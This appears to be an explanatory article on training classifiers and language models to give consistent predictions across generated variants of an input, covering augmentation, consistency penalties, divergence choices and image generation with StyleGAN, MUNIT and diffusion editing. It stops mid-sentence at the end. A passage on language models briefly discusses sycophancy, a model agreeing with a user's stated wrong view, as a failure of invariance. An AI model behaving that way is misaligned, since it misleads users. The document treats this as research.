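# Training models to give the same prediction on generated variants of an input

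## Why should a prediction stay the same when only the form of an input changes?

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network in the usual way to classify photographs of faces as "smiling" or "not smiling". They then tested it on several versions of the same face, altered mainly in colouring. The network classified one version as "not smiling" and another as "smiling". A person would give both pictures the same answer, because skin tone and make-up have no bearing on whether someone is smiling. Researchers have developed training methods to address this kind of failure. These methods produce altered versions of an input and train the network to give the same answer for all of them. Since about 2019, the altered versions have often come from generative models, which produce new data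 such as images or text and can also modify an existing input.

Changes in wording can cause the same problem as changes in colour. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested four AI systems on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue, changing only the wording and keeping the slide, the content of the question and the correct answer fixed. Accuracy did not measurably change, but 8–23% of the answers did. Answers that went from right to wrong roughly balanced those that went from wrong to right, and a switch between two wrong options does not affect accuracy. This inconsistency is a serious defect for a pathologist, because the same case should get the same diagnosis however the question is worded.

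Some tests show more stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models small dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Across 262 matched prompts and four models, rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living creature first. But like accuracy, this is a rate over many answers, and it can stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions.

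### What ordinary training leaves open

The smile detector is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The correct category for an input is its label. Most classifiers output a probability for every label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make those probabilities fit labelled examples better. The training loss measures how badly they fit. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

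Empirical risk minimization trains a model to minimize its average loss over the collected examples. As Gowal and colleagues point out, good results on the training data are guaranteed to carry over only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution. The average loss also has no term for which features of the input the network should rely on.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of boat pictures. They tend to have blue backgrounds, so a network can use the blue as evidence of a boat. The background is a nuisance factor, a feature of the input that should not affect the answer. Its link with the label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not in general, for instance when a boat is in a car park. The same paper proves that relying on such a link can lower the error on new data from the same source, so empirical risk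 minimization can be working as intended when it produces a network that uses the blue background.

Models that rely too heavily on these shortcuts can be accurate on average and still do no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed, according to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). The paper analyses a small two-layer network whose true task is the "exclusive or" rule (yes if exactly one of two conditions holds), with an easier feature that also correlates with the label. During training, the easier feature competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it, and the paper proves that the easier feature must dominate when the correlation is as strong as possible. This is a toy setting, but the result is a reason to doubt that more training of the same kind will fix the problem.

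The smile detector lacks invariance, the property that a model's prediction stays the same across a set of variants. The relevant variants are semantic variants, versions of an input that differ in form or appearance but should receive the same answer. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines an alteration as label-invariant if every label is exactly as probable given the altered input as given the original. Whether an alteration meets this definition depends on the task. A change of colouring doesn't affect whether someone is smiling, but it would change the right answer for a classifier of hair colour.

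Invariance also differs from accuracy. A classifier that answers "smiling" to every photograph is perfectly invariant and useless. A model can also be accurate without being invariant. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured this on handwritten digits with their contrast reduced or reversed. A network trained on altered copies reached 95.4% accuracy even when the test counted only the worst copy of each digit. But it scored 37.5 out of 100 on a test of whether its outputs for copies of one image were closer to each other than to its outputs for other images of the same digit.

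### Changes that no formula describes

The standard remedy is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples, giving each copy the original's label, and training on them as usual. For images, programmers typically write the alterations by hand, such as flips, crops, rotations, and a little random noise.

Hand-written code can generate variants of an input only when someone can specify the change. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) give two easy cases: a matrix that rotates an image by any chosen angle, and a five-line program that recolours the background of a handwritten digit by replacing every nearly black pixel. They observe that no such formula exists for weather. Snow settles on some surfaces and not on others, and a wet road reflects headlights, so a program needs some information about what is in the picture to add either.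 Adding make-up is also hard, because the program would first have to find the lips and eyelids.

Allowing any small change to any pixel, as much of the research on robustness does, doesn't help either, because a snowstorm changes many pixels by a large amount. *AtteConDA* (2026), a paper on street scenes, points out the same limitation in many established augmentations, which improve classifiers but can't turn a clear day into fog or night. Gowal and colleagues note that some of the more elaborate augmentations, such as pasting a patch of one photograph into another or blending two together, often produce images that are meaningless even to a human viewer.

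A generative model doesn't need a formula for snow or dusk because it learns from examples what they look like. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared generative models with hand-written rules on the same 40 clear-day photographs from car-mounted cameras. Four generative image editors and two libraries of rules each added fog, rain, snow and night. Three AI models that can interpret pictures then judged whether the new conditions looked real and whether the scene had otherwise stayed the same. They accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor and 26.3% of those from the better rule library. The rules did much better on fog, which amounts to haze and lower contrast. The judges accepted more than 60% of each library's fog images, but only 3.3% of one library's snow images.

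The judges agreed only moderately, and no human panel checked them, so the ranking deserves more trust than the percentages. The reasons for rejection matter more for training. Rule libraries almost always failed because the result looked fake, while two-thirds of the best editor's failures were solely due to changes in the contents of the scene. If an editor removes a pedestrian while adding rain, the result is not a semantic variant, and a network trained on it with the old label learns something false.

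A rule can swap a word in a text for a synonym from a list, but rewording a whole question naturally without changing what it asks takes a language model, and someone then has to check the result. For the dog-and-watercolour dilemmas, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* required each rewrite to keep the creature, the object, the setting, the numbers and the order of the options. Two judges rated every rewrite on whether it kept the meaning and the constraints, read as natural English, and really changed the wording, and a rejection by either judge on any of these criteria removed the rewrite.

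### Adding variants, penalizing disagreement, training on the worst

People use "augmentation" and "consistency" loosely for several ways of training on generated variants. To distinguish them, suppose the smile detector gives "smiling" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a smiling woman, 0.6 for a copy in warmer colours and 0.2 for a copy with heavy make-up.

Data augmentation treats these as three separate examples, all with the label "smiling". Their losses are about 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61, and training lowers the average. The procedure never compares the predictions with each other, so if they end up agreeing, it is because each has moved towards the same label.

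A consistency penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when predictions on an input and its variants differ. If we measure the difference by squaring it and summing over both labels, the warm copy contributes 0.18 and the made-up copy 0.98. This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled photographs, which Yang and colleagues describe as an advantage over plain augmentation. But for the same reason, the penalty doesn't discourage consistent mistakes. If the network had given 0.2 to all three pictures, the penalty would be zero even though all three answers would be wrong. In practice, researchers therefore add the penalty to an ordinary loss on labelled examples.

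Worst-case training searches the permitted variants for the one on which the model currently does worst, here the copy with heavy make-up, and trains on that. The reasoning is that a network that can handle the hardest variant can handle the rest. In the form that Gowal and colleagues and Robey and colleagues use, the method needs the label because it searches for the variant with the highest loss. It also requires extra computation for every example.

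These choices can be combined freely. For instance, Wang and colleagues pick the worst variant and penalize the squared difference between the network's outputs for it and for the original. "Consistency training" is a broad term for training that rewards a model for behaving similarly on related inputs, often without labels.

### From random noise to generated variants

Consistency penalties are older than the use of generative models to supply the variants. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014). Bachman and colleagues started from dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that one network behaves like many slightly different ones. They added a penalty for differences between these versions, both in their final answers and in their internal layers. When every label was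 available, this only matched ordinary dropout on handwritten digits, at 1.08% error against 1.05%. The penalty was of interest mainly because it needed no labels, so it could also be used with unlabelled images.

*Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) was one of two papers that made the approach popular that year. Its method passed each image through the network four or five times, each time with new randomness inside the network and, in some experiments, a new random crop or rotation. It penalized the squared difference between every pair of predictions. On handwritten digits with only 100 labels, the error fell from 5.44% to 0.76%. The images in that experiment were unaltered, so predictions varied only because of the randomness inside the network.

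Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced the procedure to two passes and called this a special case of the loss that Sajjadi and colleagues had proposed. On photographs of house numbers with 500 labels, error fell from 35.18% to 7.05%. A second version used only one pass and compared each new prediction with a running average of earlier ones.

Both groups ran into the problem that a classifier can be consistent but useless. Sajjadi and colleagues warned that their penalty allowed trivial solutions and paired it with another term that pushes each prediction towards a single category. Laine and Aila raised the weight of the penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When they raised it too fast, the network got stuck in a state where its classifications were meaningless.

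Generated variants came from a separate line of research, on robustness. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues recoloured photographs with StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, and in 2020 Robey and colleagues used learned changes of weather and lighting. Both groups trained the model on the variant it handled worst rather than penalizing disagreement between its predictions. Later methods combine generated variants with such a penalty. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of networks that label every pixel of a scene, describes a group of methods that restyle an image and penalize any difference between the predictions for each style.

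In language models, the nuisance factor may be the phrasing of a request or an opinion the user mentions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning that the model f should give the same output for a request x and its altered form g(x). By this definition, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when it is wrong, is a failure of invariance, because the answer changes with that view although the question is the same. They list three projects from 2025 and 2026 that train directly against such shifts, and another, by Africa and Mani, in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. For rewording, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) objects that researchers have mostly chosen paraphrases for fidelity and variety. It instead generates paraphrases that expose a model's factual weak points and uses them in training,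 which is similar to the search for the worst variant, but applied to text.

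## How can a training objective require predictions to agree?

Methods that train on variants differ mainly in their loss formula. Let x be a photograph and x′ a variant of it. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels, and ℓ(x) the usual loss, −ln of the probability on the correct label. The smile detector gave the photograph of the smiling woman a probability of 0.9 and the copy in warmer colours 0.6, so ℓ(x) is 0.105 and ℓ(x′) is 0.511.

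| Objective | What training minimizes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | average of ℓ(x) and ℓ(x′) | 0.308 |
| Consistency penalty | ℓ(x) + λ · D(p(x), p(x′)) | 0.219 if λ = 0.5; 0.558 if λ = 2 |
| Hard constraint | ℓ(x), subject to p(x) = p(x′) | ruled out, since 0.9 ≠ 0.6 |
| Worst-case training | the larger of ℓ(x) and ℓ(x′) | 0.511 |

With more variants, the average, the constraint or the maximum covers all of them. D stands for some measure of distance between two predictions, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses. The table uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all labels, of the first probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. Here that gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226.

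The weight λ affects which changes count as improvements. Raising the variant's prediction to 0.9 would lower the total loss under any positive weight. But suppose the network can reach agreement only by lowering its prediction for the original to 0.6. The penalty then disappears, and the labelled loss rises to 0.511, which becomes the new total. This is higher than the current total of 0.219 when λ = 0.5, but lower than the current total of 0.558 when λ = 2, so with the larger weight, minimising the objective can make a good prediction worse to reach agreement.

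### Agreement without a penalty

Augmentation encourages some agreement even though its loss has no term for it. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 to the correct label on two variants, for an average loss of 0.342. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same average but a lower average loss, 0.308, because the loss falls more at the weaker prediction than it rises at the stronger one.

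Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, tested training without this effect. They averaged the probabilities over eight variants and computed a single loss from the average, so both pairs above would get the same loss. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, this gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% when they averaged the losses. The averaged prediction was invariant by construction, but the individual predictions had become less alike. Adding a penalty on the individual predictions eliminated the difference in accuracy.

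Worst-case training doesn't compare predictions, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*. It trains on the variant with the highest loss until another variant's loss is higher, which tends to even out the losses. But when there are three or more labels, equal losses don't guarantee equal predictions. A network can give the correct label a probability of 0.4 on two variants of a picture and put the remaining 0.6 on a different wrong label each time.

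### The hard constraint and its softer relatives

As λ goes to infinity, the penalty becomes the hard constraint that predictions agree exactly. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable when the alterations never change the correct label. If some do, λ must be finite, because exact agreement would force the network to make errors.

The constraint that predictions agree is hard to meet even with perfect variants. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) writes it as f(G(x, e)) = f(x), where f is the network being trained and G is a model that re-creates the input x under different conditions e. The equality must hold for almost every input and every condition, but the training data cover only some conditions. G is usually unknown, and adding a penalty to the loss doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the constraint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)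 still lists these obstacles.

The method in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) minimizes the loss on the originals while trying to keep the average loss on the hardest variants below a tolerance ε. The researcher chooses ε, and training automatically adjusts the weight on the variants' loss, raising it while that loss is above ε and lowering it once the loss is below. A weight of 3, for example, amounts to training on a hard variant three-quarters of the time and on the original the rest of the time.

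One argument for setting a tolerance ε is that it describes the result someone wants, whereas the weight needed to get that result depends on the amount of data, the network and the training procedure. The proposed procedure is not guaranteed to meet the tolerance, although similar procedures have worked well in experiments. The constraint also limits the loss rather than the disagreement between predictions, so it needs labels and can't detect when a prediction changes from one wrong answer to another.

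### What to compare, and how to measure the distance

A penalty can compare a network's activations, logits or probabilities for two pictures. A network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before (its activations) into new ones. The last layer produces one score per label, called a logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If two pictures have the same activations in one of these layers, they also have the same logits and probabilities. But they can have the same probabilities without having the same activations or logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for instance, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Requiring earlier layers to match is therefore stricter than requiring only the probabilities to match.

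Wang and colleagues tested six distances on two image collections, with changes of texture, rotation and contrast. Comparing logits worked best. Comparing probabilities or the layer before the logits gave substantially worse results. In their 2020 version, they recommend logits because using them increases the penalty's effect on training. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have a squared difference of less than 0.0001, but the gap between the two logits behind them changes by 2.3, which is 5.3 when squared. A penalty on logits can therefore still change the network when a penalty on probabilities has almost no effect.

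The squared difference between two predictions is the same in either order, but the KL divergence in the example is 0.226 from the original to the variant and 0.311 from the variant to the original. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, so one badly generated picture could dominate the loss. If the network gave the class a probability of only 0.001 on the variant, the divergence from the original would be 5.9.

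Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. This is the mean KL divergence from each prediction to the average of the predictions. Here the average is 0.75 and the divergence is 0.063. They explain the divergence as the average information that a label drawn at random from one of the predictions gives about which prediction it came from. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.69 for two classes, and for the bad picture it is only 0.52. AugMix applies the divergence to an original and two variants. Using only one variant worked less well, and adding a third helped little.

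Wang and colleagues recommend the squared difference between logits, although no distance was best on every test. On rotated digits, KL divergence scored best for invariance, at 71.9 against 65.4 for the squared difference. On digits with altered texture, its accuracy averaged 68.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, which suggests that at least one run failed completely. This may be due more to their setup than to KL divergence itself, because they report results for distances applied to logits, and KL divergence is meant for probabilities. Botev and colleagues applied it to probabilities and successfully trained large ImageNet networks with it.

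### Which prediction should move?

When two predictions differ, training can move either of them. Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each of the network's internal numbers changes slightly. In the example, suppose the network could adjust the logits for the two pictures separately. The label pushes the original's prediction up with a strength of 0.1. The KL penalty pushes the variant's prediction up with a strength of 0.3λ, but it also pushes the original's down with a strength of 0.16λ. At λ = 1, the penalty's push on the original outweighs the label's, so training makes a correct and confident prediction worse.

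A stopped gradient prevents this. The training program treats p(x) as a fixed number when it computes the effect of the penalty, so only the variant's prediction moves. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) take the prediction for the original from a frozen copy of the current network, which they renew at every step. Their formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions (0.551 in the example) instead of the KL divergence. With a fixed target, this doesn't affect training, because the two differ only by a constant (here 0.325).

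*AlphaMatch* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2020) reports that researchers chose the stopped gradient because it performed better. Gong and colleagues think it probably helps because information then passes only from the original to the variant, which interferes less with learning from the labels, but they call a full explanation an open question. They also note that the target changes after every step, so the procedure doesn't minimize any fixed formula and may never settle. With few labels, they saw the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' method drop significantly during long training.

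Their alternative repeatedly computes a compromise between the current predictions for the original and its variants, then moves all of those predictions towards it. This does minimize a fixed formula. With four labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their complete method reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier method. Both figures varied by more than three points between runs, and the method also used a different distance, so the result is weak evidence that the compromise step itself helps.

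Other methods adjust every prediction during training. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) passes the gradient through both sides of a Jensen-Shannon penalty, which required replacing the standard software routine. Botev and colleagues average the KL divergence over all pairs of variants in both directions, which gives 0.269 in the example. Every picture in their setup is a random variant, so no unaltered original can serve as the target.

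### How large should the weight be?

The effect of a weight depends on the distance it multiplies. Botev and colleagues use λ = 1 and argue that this is natural because KL divergence has the same unit as the labelled loss. In their tests, accuracy changed little around this value and fell when the weight was very large. Xie and colleagues also use 1 in most of their experiments. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) reports that AugMix used 12, and uses the same value itself. This weight is less strict than it sounds because Jensen-Shannon divergences are small. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, twelve times the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.76, about the same as 3.4 times the KL divergence.

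Wang and colleagues searched between 0.0000001 and 1, which makes sense for a penalty on logits, where differences can be large.

In at least one test on text, the penalty's weight hardly mattered. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) trained a model to judge how two sentences relate logically, using variants with a stretch of the text removed. Accuracy was 88.21% without a Jensen-Shannon penalty, 88.36% with a weight of 1, and 88.12% with a weight of 3. The differences are tiny, but they fit the pattern that too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy.

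### Why agreement alone is not enough

A model that gives every input the same answer always has a penalty of zero. Wang and colleagues warn that putting a large weight on the penalty pushes training towards such a solution, in which every picture has the same internal representation.

The loss on labelled examples discourages a network from giving the same answer for every input. If half of the labelled photographs show a smile, the best constant answer is a probability of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.693. A network that assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every picture and every variant has a loss of 0.105. Both networks have a penalty of zero, so only the labelled loss favours the second.

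This protection has limits. At the start of training, the network can't yet recognize a smile, and a constant answer may be the quickest way to lower the total loss. That is a good reason to raise the weight slowly, as Laine and Aila did. Labels also don't directly constrain predictions on unlabelled pictures. A large network could memorize 100 labelled photographs and give the same answer for all the others. Its labelled loss would be near zero, and it would incur no penalty on the unlabelled photographs.

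Language models often answer questions for which nobody has written a correct answer. Pres and colleagues allow a reference model to replace labels. The reference is typically a copy of the model from before consistency training, and the objective includes the KL divergence between the trained model and this reference. Suppose a reference smile detector gives "smiling" a probability of 0.9 on smiling faces and 0.1 on other pictures. If a model always answers 0.5, its KL term is 0.51 on each picture.

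In a language model, the constant answer may be a vague one. Pres and colleagues warn of models that become so cautious that they never contradict themselves. A term that penalizes departures from a reference model discourages this, but it also penalizes correcting any mistakes the reference model makes.

### Training on inputs without labels

The penalty D(p(x), p(x′)) requires no label, unlike ℓ(x′), so Xie and colleagues compute the ordinary loss on a small labelled set and the penalty on a much larger unlabelled one, then add the two.

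Suppose every possible input is a point, and a line joins two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. Augmentation carries a label from a labelled point only to its direct neighbours. A consistency penalty also encourages agreement between those neighbours and their own neighbours, so a single label can spread through a whole connected group. In one illustration with 15 points, augmentation determines the labels of nine, while the penalty with the same alterations determines all 15.

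They also calculate how many labels this takes. Suppose the inputs form ten groups of equal size, and someone labels 20 inputs at random. A new input has a 12% chance of falling into a group without a label. If the alterations are so slight that the inputs break up into 100 groups, the chance is 82%. This is an argument for variants that differ a lot from the original. But the calculation assumes that no alteration ever changes the correct label. If an alteration linked a smiling face to an unsmiling one, it would join two groups that should stay separate, and the wrong label could spread between them.

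Xie and colleagues refine the objective by skipping inputs on which the network's highest probability is below a threshold, 0.8 for CIFAR-10. They also sharpen the target, moving it closer to certainty. With their setting, a prediction of 0.9 would become a target of 0.996. Both steps rely on confident predictions being mostly correct.

*Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* measures the share of images for which the network's top answer is the same before and after an alteration. Neither this measure nor the penalty needs labels, and a network that gives the same answer for every image scores perfectly on both.

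### From equal answers to related answers

The formulas so far compare lists of probabilities, which works when there is a fixed set of labels. Written answers can agree without sharing a word, so Pres and colleagues start from a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs. If R holds for the inputs, S should hold for the outputs. For reworded questions, R holds when two questions have the same meaning, and S holds when two answers do. They define a score φ that is −1 when R holds but S doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

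The training objective is then to raise the average of φ over answers sampled at random from the model. Unlike the earlier penalties, this rewards certainty as well as agreement. In the smile example, if the model samples an answer for each picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the two answers differ 42% of the time, so the average score is −0.42. If both probabilities were 0.6, the KL penalty would be zero, but the sampled answers would differ 48% of the time and the average score would fall to −0.48.

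Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ with an ordinary objective L, which training tries to maximize. L may come from labels or from a reference model.

The hard form maximizes L among models whose average φ is exactly 0. Gradients generally can't enforce this constraint in a language model, so in practice a program generates several answers and discards those that violate it. The soft form maximizes L + λ · φ, with φ averaged over sampled answers, and corresponds to the consistency penalty. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, can optimize the soft form with φ as the reward.

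The third form, posterior regularization, moves the model towards the closest consistent distribution of answers. It maximizes L minus the smallest KL(q ‖ p), where p is the model's distribution and q ranges over the distributions that satisfy the rule. The usual shortcut is to sample answers, keep the consistent ones and train on those. In the smile example, both answers are "smiling" 54% of the time and both are "not smiling" 4% of the time. "Smiling" therefore makes up 93% of the pairs that agree, and this share becomes the target for both pictures. The same arithmetic turns predictions of 0.2 and 0.3 into a target of 0.10. Without other information in L, the method strengthens whichever answer was already more likely.

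Pres and colleagues raise the objection that their framework only moves the difficulty into defining the relations. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than producing a consistent answer, and that language models can do the judging. This reply is convincing for multiple-choice questions, but less so for long answers, which may agree on the main point and conflict on a detail.

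When the output should change with the input, the objective can require equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), instead of invariance, f(g(x)) = f(x). Here g′ is the change in the output that corresponds to the change g in the input. For example, a smile detector should give the same answer for a mirrored photograph, but a program that locates the mouth should report the mirrored position. A penalty can enforce equivariance too, by applying g′ to the original's output before comparing it with the variant's.

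Pres and colleagues give the example of a language model judging two statements that contradict each other. If the model labels one true, it should label the other false. The questions "Is the shop open on Sundays?" and "Is the shop closed on Sundays?" differ by one word, like many paraphrases, but have opposite answers. An invariance penalty on this pair would train the model to give the same answer to both.

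## How are new versions of an image generated?

Generating variants is difficult because a model has to change the nuisance factors without changing what determines the answer, and it often can't control the two separately. Researchers have mostly tried three approaches: recombining the numbers a face generator uses to produce an image, learning a change such as snowfall from two sets of photographs, and adding noise to a picture and then removing it under new instructions.

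### Swapping the fine part of a face's code

A generative model produces an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. In a disentangled representation, different parts of the code control separate features of the image. StyleGAN partly separates features in this way. It turns random numbers into an intermediate code whose parts act at different resolutions. The coarse parts affect features such as pose, and the fine parts mainly affect the colour scheme. In the program that Gowal and colleagues published, the intermediate code of a face is a table of 18 rows of 512 numbers. They treat the first eight rows as coarse and the other ten as fine.

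A variant combines the coarse rows of one face's code with the fine rows of another's. Let z∥ be the coarse part, z⊥ the fine part, and dec the network that turns a code into a picture. If photograph A is dec(z∥ᴬ, z⊥ᴬ), the variant is dec(z∥ᴬ, z⊥ᴮ), and it keeps A's label. Face B need not be a real photograph, because StyleGAN can generate a fine part from random numbers. The method never averages two fine parts, because the average of two valid codes may not be valid.

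Keeping the label y is correct if P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥). This conditional independence assumption means that the fine part z⊥ gives no further information about the label once the coarse part z∥ is known. An ideal classifier would then give the same answer for every fine part.

For smiles, the assumption is reasonable but probably not exact. Gowal and colleagues noticed that brighter skin and rosier cheeks made their ordinary detector more likely to predict "smiling". They suggest that such pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, the fine part gives some information about the label when the mouth is hard to see. A network that learns to ignore the fine part loses this weak clue, but the lighting no longer causes it to make mistakes.

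The researcher decides which part of the code is irrelevant, and every variant keeps the original label. This assumes that changing that part doesn't change the correct answer. The assumption would be false for a lipstick detector, and the procedure wouldn't reveal the error. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable split is rarely available, because people don't always know which variations should affect the answer. They also tested three facial attributes besides smiling but withheld the names as sensitive, so readers can't judge whether the assumption holds for those.

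### Recovering the code of a real photograph

StyleGAN turns codes into pictures, but it has no built-in way to find the code for an existing photograph, so Gowal and colleagues search for it. They start from the average of many random codes. Then they generate a picture from the code, compare it with the photograph, and adjust the code to reduce the difference, repeating these steps 2,000 times per photograph. This takes a lot of computation for a large collection, but they only have to do it once, before training the classifier.

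The comparison uses pixels and a perceptual loss. The perceptual loss is the sum of squared differences between the two pictures' activations at three layers of a network already trained to classify photographs. A tiny shift can change many pixels in a picture of a face while leaving its activations similar.

Several codes can produce the same picture, but some of them give poor results once the fine part changes. So at each step, the program also generates a version with a random fine part and penalizes differences between its activations and the photograph's, with one-fifth of the weight. This steers the search towards codes that still work after mixing.

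The recovered code reproduces the photograph only approximately, and any error carries over to all its variants. If the reconstruction loses a faint smile, every variant shows a neutral face labelled "smiling", even if the change of colour is itself harmless. Gowal and colleagues report no human check for such cases.

The generator's training data also limit which variants it produces. Gowal and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in red, green or blue. When the generator had learned from a balanced mix of colours, a simple classifier trained on random recolourings reached 88.6% accuracy. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, accuracy fell to 53.6%, because random sampling rarely produced green or blue variants. Searching for hard variants instead of drawing them at random avoided this drop.

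### Learning a change from two sets of photographs

Mixing codes can only make changes that the generator happens to separate, and StyleGAN's fine rows have no setting for snow. Robey and colleagues instead define a change by example, using one set of images without it and another with it, such as road signs in sunshine and road signs in snow. The images need no labels, and the two sets don't have to show the same signs. Sometimes sorting an existing collection is enough, for instance by dividing photographs of house numbers into low and high contrast.

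A model of variation, G(x, δ), is trained on these sets, where x is an image from the first set and δ is a short list of numbers that controls the kind or degree of change. A sunny scene has many possible snowy versions, and different values of δ should produce anything from a dusting to a blizzard. During training, δ is random, and the aim is for the outputs of G to have the same distribution as the second set.

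Robey and colleagues use an existing image-to-image translation network called MUNIT. Its encoder splits a picture into a code for the content and a code for the nuisance factors, and its decoder rebuilds a picture from the two. To create a variant, they keep the content code, replace the nuisance code with a new δ and decode the pair. Further networks learn to distinguish the generated images from real images of the second set, which pushes the generated images to look more realistic. A δ of two numbers was enough for images of digits and house numbers, but larger images needed eight. If δ has too few numbers, G can't cover the full range of conditions, and if it has too many, searching for a difficult variant becomes hard.

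The researcher chooses the two sets, but training determines what each number in δ controls. Any systematic difference between the sets also becomes part of the change. If the snowy photographs came from a region with more lorries, a network that matched their distribution would have to add lorries. Matching the distribution also doesn't guarantee that the network preserves each image's content. A network could swap stop signs with equally common speed-limit signs without changing the overall mix of signs. The separate content code is meant to prevent such swaps, but it may not always do so.

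Each new condition requires training another G, but a trained G produces variants without a separate optimization for each photograph. It can also work on new subjects, as when Robey and colleagues trained some Gs on ten ImageNet categories and then used them on 50 others. They also applied two Gs in sequence, for example to make pictures both brighter and snowier when no training picture was both.

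To test how much the quality of the generating model G matters, Robey and colleagues trained G to vary an image's contrast, saved it at eight points from 10 to 4,000 training steps, and trained classifiers with each saved version. After 10 steps, G produced random noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without variants. Classifiers trained with later versions were more accurate on high-contrast pictures. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to produce realistic images, and how to ensure that it does remains an open problem.

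### Editing by adding and removing noise

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the random noise that a program has added to images in varying amounts. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The network can also receive a condition, such as a sentence or a list of attributes, which influences the image.

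To edit an existing picture, the program first mixes it with noise. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (2026), which edits chest X-rays, gives the formula z_T = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where z is the picture's code, ε is random noise, and ᾱ sets the proportions. If ᾱ is 0.25, the program halves each number in the code and adds noise multiplied by 0.87. The network then removes the noise under the new condition. With more noise, the edit can change more of the picture, but less of the original is kept.

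Inversion finds the noise from which the model would regenerate the original image, instead of adding random noise. It does this by running a deterministic version of the denoising steps backwards. Running the steps forwards again with a different condition produces the edited image.

Text-guided editing changes an image to match a written description. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes several such methods. DiffusionCLIP optimizes the denoising process so that the image matches the text, and adds a loss that preserves the subject's identity. Pix2Pix-Zero edits images without further training or a hand-drawn outline of the area to change. DIAGen varies lighting and background.

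A short description leaves most of the picture unspecified, so the model fills in the rest based on its training data. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* that even minor text edits can produce unrelated changes because the model follows correlations in those data. If most grey-haired people in the data wore glasses, a request for grey hair might add glasses too.

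One remedy is a mask that limits where the edit applies. The X-ray method uses an outline of the organs to preserve the anatomy. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets a user switch named concepts on or off and computes a mask that confines the edit to the most relevant regions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applies the same idea to data augmentation. It divides each image into foreground and background, assuming that only the foreground determines the label. This works well for a boat in front of blue water, but a mask controls only where an image changes, so it can't separate lipstick from a smile, since both affect the mouth.

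### Specifying which features cause which

Changing one feature of a face in an image should sometimes change others. A person who stops smiling will often close their mouth, but shouldn't lose their glasses. Rasal and colleagues represent these expectations with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their model of faces, smiling, an open mouth and glasses all affect the image, and smiling also affects whether the mouth is open.

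The model can then generate a counterfactual, which shows how this particular photograph would have looked if one feature had been different. This takes three steps:

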